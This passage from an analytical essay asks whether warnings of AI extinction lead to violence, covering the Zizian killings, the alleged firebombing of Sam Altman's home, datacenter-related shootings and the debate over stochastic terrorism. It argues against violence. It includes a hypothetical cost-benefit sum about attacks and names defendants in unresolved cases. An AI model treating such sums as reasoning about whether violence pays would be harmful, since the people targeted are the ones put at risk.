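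A better reply is that violence loses more time than it gains. The pause proposed in 2023 would have applied to every laboratory at once, whereas an attack hits one company and turns people against the cause. One commenter thought that attacks would also weaken the safety teams inside AI companies. As an invented example, suppose an attack delays superintelligence by a month, which raises humanity's chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points. Suppose the backlash also lowers the chance of a treaty that would save everyone by one percentage point, from 10 percent to 9 percent. The attack then does ten times as much harm as good, without counting the harm to its victims.

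But this calculation depends on the treaty having a decent chance. A reader who puts that chance near zero, as Yudkowsky seemed to do in 2023, has little to lose from a backlash. His pessimism about governments therefore weakens his best practical argument against violence.

The evidence on whether violence works is also less firm than Yudkowsky suggested in the essay. He wrote that statistics favour nonviolent movements but named no study. A commenter who had reviewed the research on protests gave an 80 percent chance that violent protests don't work, but only a 40 percent chance that they backfire. The commenter thought the research was too coarse to show what happens when a mostly peaceful movement has a violent fringe, the relevant case here. Others objected that successful rebels tend to erase or excuse their violence afterwards, so the record may make violence look less effective than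 it was.

Other objections concerned the state. One commenter asked what people should do when the authorities refuse to act. Another replied that anyone who tried to stop AI by force would be fighting the American and Chinese militaries, which is much harder than winning a vote. A commenter living in Russia described laws so broad that everybody breaks them, so nobody can avoid the state's violence by obeying. Another pointed out that Parliament justified fighting the king in the English Civil War by appealing to norms he had broken.

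These are good reasons not to call everything a government does lawful. Yudkowsky partly anticipated them by limiting his claim to well-run states. In 2023 he had gone further, accepting that some unlawful force may be right when he said one could make a case for John Brown, the American abolitionist who took up arms against slavery. So the distinction between lawful and unlawful force can't by itself show that private violence is always wrong. But a bad government doesn't make a lone actor more predictable to the people he might attack or better at judging who deserves to be attacked.

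One objection is that saying violence "would not work" sounds like saying "it would be fine if it did". One commenter described readers who had reacted this way, and said that long arguments about effectiveness make people uneasy because they expect to hear that murder is wrong. Yudkowsky denied the implication and pointed to his older essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. In the 2026 essay he explained that a moral appeal would convince only some readers, while the practical argument should reach everyone.

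The practical argument against violence is a sensible one to make to someone who has already decided that ordinary morality doesn't apply in an emergency, but a poor one to rely on alone. It depends on a frightened and perhaps isolated person correctly estimating how an attack would affect companies, voters and governments, which someone who believes that they must not kill people doesn't have to do.

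## What do the attacks of 2025 and 2026 show about warnings of AI extinction?

Critics who say that warnings of AI extinction lead to violence usually cite the killings connected with a small group called the Zizians and the attack on Sam Altman's home on April 10, 2026. The attack on Altman's home is much better evidence for their claim, because the man charged with it had said that AI would probably end the human race. None of the motives reported for the Zizian killings involves AI.

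### The Zizians

The group is named after Ziz LaSota, a computer engineering graduate who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area hoping to join the rationalists, a community devoted to clear thinking in which worry about AI is common. She avidly read LessWrong, the community's main forum, and Yudkowsky's serial *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. The people called Zizians don't use the name, and don't consider themselves a group with a leader. They combined anarchism and strict veganism with their own theories, including one that the two halves of a person's brain can have different genders and conflicting interests.

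LaSota and her associates fell out with the rationalists years before the killings began. They accused Yudkowsky's institute and the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran events for the community, of discriminating against trans women, misusing donations and ignoring animals in the pursuit of safe AI. The center stopped inviting LaSota after its staff raised concerns about her. In 2019 she and three others protested at one of its retreats, some of them in robes and masks, and police arrested all four. Someone in the community then published an anonymous warning that called the group a cult and coined the name "Zizians".

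Investigators have since linked the group to six deaths. Much of what is publicly known about them comes from prosecutors, and the courts have yet to test it.

| Date and place | Who died | What happened, as reported or alleged | Court case |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 15, 2022, Vallejo, California | Emma Borhanian, an associate of LaSota | Curtis Lind, a landlord of about 80 who had sued members of the group for unpaid rent, said that several people attacked him. He shot two of them, killing Borhanian. | Prosecutors charged two of the alleged attackers with her murder, on the theory that they provoked the shooting. The trial is due to start in January 2027. |
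| December 31, 2022, Chester Heights, Pennsylvania | Richard and Rita Zajko, aged 72 and 69 | Someone shot the couple in their home. Prosecutors say their daughter Michelle arranged it. | Prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko with first-degree murder and conspiracy in June 2026. |
| January 17, 2025, Vallejo | Curtis Lind | Someone stabbed Lind to death before he could testify about the 2022 attack. | Prosecutors charged an associate of the group with murder. |
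| January 20, 2025, Coventry, Vermont | David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, an associate of the group | Maland stopped a car carrying Bauckholt and Teresa Youngblut, and a shootout followed. | Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to charges over Maland's death and could face the death penalty. |

The cases are moving slowly. *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (Keays, 2026) describes a hearing in September 2026, the first in Youngblut's case for more than a year. The judge was unhappy with how slowly the two sides were exchanging evidence and said she would hold regular hearings. In the Pennsylvania case, the prosecutor told reporters he was certain Michelle Zajko had been in the house but did not know who her accomplices were (Keays, 2026, *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*). Zajko had written to the media a year earlier, "I didn't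 murder my parents."

LaSota herself faces gun, drug and trespassing charges, but none over the deaths. She has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of possessing firearms as a fugitive and will act as her own lawyer, according to *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026).

Two of the six dead, Borhanian and Bauckholt, belonged to the group's own circle and died in confrontations with Lind and with border agents. The other four were Lind, a landlord; the Zajkos, a retired-age couple who were a suspect's parents; and Maland, a border agent who happened to stop a car. None of these four built AI. Lind had a money dispute with his tenants and was about to testify against two of them, which is a common motive for murder.

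Jordyn Abrams, a researcher at George Washington University's Program on Extremism, nevertheless includes the group among people driven to violence by fear of AI. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) writes that LaSota came to see AI as a threat to humanity and "embraced the use of violence to stop it". LaSota did worry about AI, and her writings seemed increasingly violent to readers. But the group's choice of victims would be very strange if it had wanted to stop AI by force. Its only known quarrels in the AI field were with organisations that warn about AI, and those quarrels involved accusations and a protest.

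Newspapers sometimes left the same impression. In the headline of its long profile in July 2025, The New York Times wrote that LaSota had wanted to save the world from AI, and "Then the Killings Started". The headline has the order of events right, but a reader could easily take the first as the cause of the second.

A more plausible complaint is about other rationalist ideas. Yudkowsky had proposed "timeless decision theory", an account of rational choice in which people can do better by being the kind of person who never gives in to blackmail, even if giving in would do them less harm on a particular occasion. The Zizians took it to demand unyielding opposition to anything they considered morally wrong. People who think that way about a landlord's lawsuit may well make the dispute more dangerous. The Zizians also valued "heroic responsibility", the idea in Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* serial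 that whoever sees a problem must make sure it gets solved, regardless of whose job it officially is.

If those ideas contributed, they did so through years of close contact among people who lived together on boats and then in trailers, whereas stochastic terrorism is supposed to work on strangers. Warnings about AI may still have played a part at the very beginning, because they helped draw LaSota and others to the Bay Area, and an employee of the Center for Applied Rationality said that LaSota recruited isolated and vulnerable people. But the warnings explain few of the many steps between coming to California to save the world and killing a landlord.

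The man charged with Lind's murder dictated a statement to reporters, addressed to Yudkowsky, in which he said he was a former follower. Yudkowsky refused to read it, saying that "audience should not be a reward for crime."

### The attack on Altman's home

Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, is a far better fit. Prosecutors say he threw a Molotov cocktail over the fence of Altman's San Francisco home, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and told security guards he wanted to burn it down and kill everyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors also say he had written about his opposition to AI companies and was carrying a document with the names and addresses of AI executives, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

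Abrams writes that the document also described humanity's coming destruction by AI. Before the attack, Moreno-Gama told reporters making an episode of the podcast *The Last Invention* that he believed AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race". If the allegations are true, he feared extinction, blamed particular people for it and targeted one of them, which is the sequence critics had been predicting since at least 2023.

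He had also posted 34 messages in the public Discord group chat of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. So he had found the organised movement, not just a frightening headline. Talking to other worried people could have deepened his fear, but a campaign also gives frightened people something peaceful to do. The number of messages doesn't show which effect it had on him.

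Four days after the attack, Moreno-Gama's public defender, Diamond Ward, called the attempted murder charge unjust and the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). At a hearing in July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant gets treatment instead of an ordinary prosecution. The defence wasn't requesting diversion at the time, but said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and also faces federal charges. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19, when prosecutors have to show that they have enough evidence for a trial.

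Psychosis would not by itself absolve the people who warn about AI, because under the stochastic model the rare listener who attacks is expected to be unusual in some way. But it makes it much harder to tell what would have happened without the warnings. A young man in a psychotic crisis who had never heard of superintelligence might have fixed on some other danger, or he might have stayed at home. In the first case, the warnings would not have made him an attacker, but they would still have led him to target Altman.

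It is also uncertain whether he acted alone. According to Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, San Francisco police were looking in June for a young woman they thought might be a co-conspirator. She had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout for him. The call is weak evidence of a plot. But if she helped plan the attack, the case would be partly an ordinary conspiracy, and critics would also have to ask what she believed.

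The originator is also hard to identify. Somebody who followed AI news in 2025 could have heard from Yudkowsky, activists, podcasts or the AI companies themselves that AI might kill everyone. In the trailer for a recent documentary, *The AI Doc*, a speaker says they know AI-risk researchers who don't expect their children to reach high school. RAND Europe's study of the Halle synagogue attack met the same difficulty, because several speakers had overlapping messages. Moreno-Gama's case supports the general claim that fear of AI extinction can contribute to an attack, but it doesn't show whose words contributed.

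### Attacks over datacenters

On April 6, four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilman who had supported a datacenter project in his district. A note under his doormat read "No Data Centers". *Beyond Misuse*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, discusses both attacks and suggests that the rapid spread of AI may be creating grievances that don't fit the usual categories of terrorism.

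Three words on a note don't show why the writer opposed datacenters, but the likelier reasons are local. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* lists job losses, datacenters' energy and water use, and surveillance among the things that turn people against AI. It also cautions that two incidents don't establish a unified movement.

The Soufan Center (2025), a security research organisation, had already found calls in online discussions to destroy datacenters before they destroyed people's livelihoods. It also noted that protesters in Nepal had set fire to a datacenter in Kathmandu, cutting internet access across the country. That wasn't an AI datacenter, and the protests were about issues such as corruption and unemployment. The Soufan Center worried that datacenters might become symbolic targets if people came to blame AI for their economic troubles.

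These cases help in estimating how many attacks would happen without warnings of extinction. People who hate a new technology sometimes attack it or its makers without any theory of superintelligence. Long before AI-risk rhetoric had a mass audience, Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, bombed people for nearly 20 years because he thought industrial society had been a disaster. As AI spreads, some attacks on the industry would probably happen even if nobody had ever predicted extinction, so a critic who attributes every attack to doomers' warnings will overestimate the warnings' effect. The Indianapolis shooting is evidence about a different grievance, so it doesn't show that the warnings are harmless either.

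### Who blamed whom

After the attack on Altman's home, Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, and Garry Tan, who heads the startup investor Y Combinator, blamed doomers. Both had reasons to be angry, since Lehane works for Altman and Altman used to run Y Combinator. They also had something to gain, because the people they blamed want laws that would stop the most ambitious AI projects. OpenAI would have to follow such laws, and Y Combinator invests in AI companies. Because of these interests, their claim needs evidence, though it may still be right.

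Abrams and the technology site Gizmodo pointed instead to AI executives' own warnings. Abrams, who has no obvious commercial interest in the matter, does not use the phrase "stochastic terrorism" but describes much the same mechanism. In Abrams's account, apocalyptic talk makes people more tolerant of risk and makes extreme action seem justified, and industry leaders have supplied a lot of that talk. Elon Musk called AI a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization". Anthropic called for slower development worldwide to keep humans from losing control of AI systems. Altman told a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

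Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Altman's remark to the Senate is mild. Abrams also cites the investor Peter Thiel's lectures about a coming luddite antichrist, but a luddite opposes technology, so the lectures gave listeners little reason to attack an AI company. A better example is the one-sentence statement that Altman, Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed in May 2023, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When the people building a technology say it might kill everyone, a frightened listener has less reason to dismiss the idea as a fantasy of outsiders.

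AI executives generally present extinction as a risk that careful companies can manage, which gives listeners some reason to let those companies continue, whereas Yudkowsky says that companies can't manage it. If warnings are dangerous because they make people feel that violence is the only option left, his message is more dangerous, even though the executives reach more people.

Abrams wants the industry to stay open about risks while avoiding "doomerism", and to base what it says on facts rather than fear. This is sensible advice for trailers and slogans, but it doesn't help someone who has concluded from the evidence that everyone is likely to die, because that conclusion is frightening however calmly they state it.

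Leaders of the movement condemned violence, and its defenders said that any large cause attracts some unstable people. A poll cited in Abrams's own article supports the defenders, because it shows how common it is to believe that the end is near, and this belief evidently makes very few people kill. In the 2022 poll, nearly 40 percent of Americans, or about 100 million adults, believed they were living in the end times. If one in a million of them became a deadly attacker each year, there would be about 100 such attackers a year, but Nowrasteh counted only about four deadly terrorists a year in the United States for all causes together.

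Critics have a good answer to this. Most people who expect the end times think God will bring them about, so there is nobody to attack. Warnings about AI can come with near certainty, a short deadline and the names of the people responsible, and critics say the concept of stochastic terrorism describes exactly this combination. Certainty removes a reason to wait. The deadline makes slow, peaceful methods look useless, and the names give an attacker a target.

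The combination of certainty, urgency and specificity does look more dangerous than a vague sense of doom, but true warnings can have it too. An engineer might be sure that a dam will burst next week and name the company that refuses to drain the reservoir. Nobody would want the engineer to keep quiet because a resident might attack the company's manager, which is why defenders say that speech about a grave danger should not depend on what one attacker might do. The engineer still should not claim more certainty than the measurements support or suggest that the manager wants people to drown, and people who warn about AI can show the same restraint.

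Some critics not only blamed the warnings but also treated calls for regulation as a concession to extremists. Two researchers interviewed by The National (2026), Yannick Veilleux-Lepage and his colleague Lubrano, warned against equating extremism with organised opposition to datacenters or demands for AI regulation. Veilleux-Lepage said that technology executives make this mistake too often. Lubrano thought that listening to people hurt by progress could make extremism less likely. If he is right, using an attack to discredit peaceful campaigners might increase the danger by convincing desperate people that legal methods don't work.

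In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky replied to people who had called his airstrike proposal a disguised incitement to unlawful violence. He thought they were "reaching pretty hard", and that opponents of regulation found it convenient to believe that fear of extinction must lead to something unacceptable. He suggested asking them whether, if they read that he had been arrested for attacking an AI company's headquarters, they would conclude that superintelligence was never going to happen. He wrote that they just stare blankly. The question fairly tests whether violence would work, but it doesn't answer the charge against his rhetoric, because someone may attack even if violence wouldn't work.

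He has a stronger complaint against the accelerationists who taunted activists for not being violent. They presumably meant to mock the activists, not recruit them, but telling frightened people that only violence would prove their sincerity is much closer to encouraging an attack than telling them that AI is dangerous. Intent doesn't matter on the probability reading, so the taunts would also count as stochastic terrorism if they made an attack more likely.
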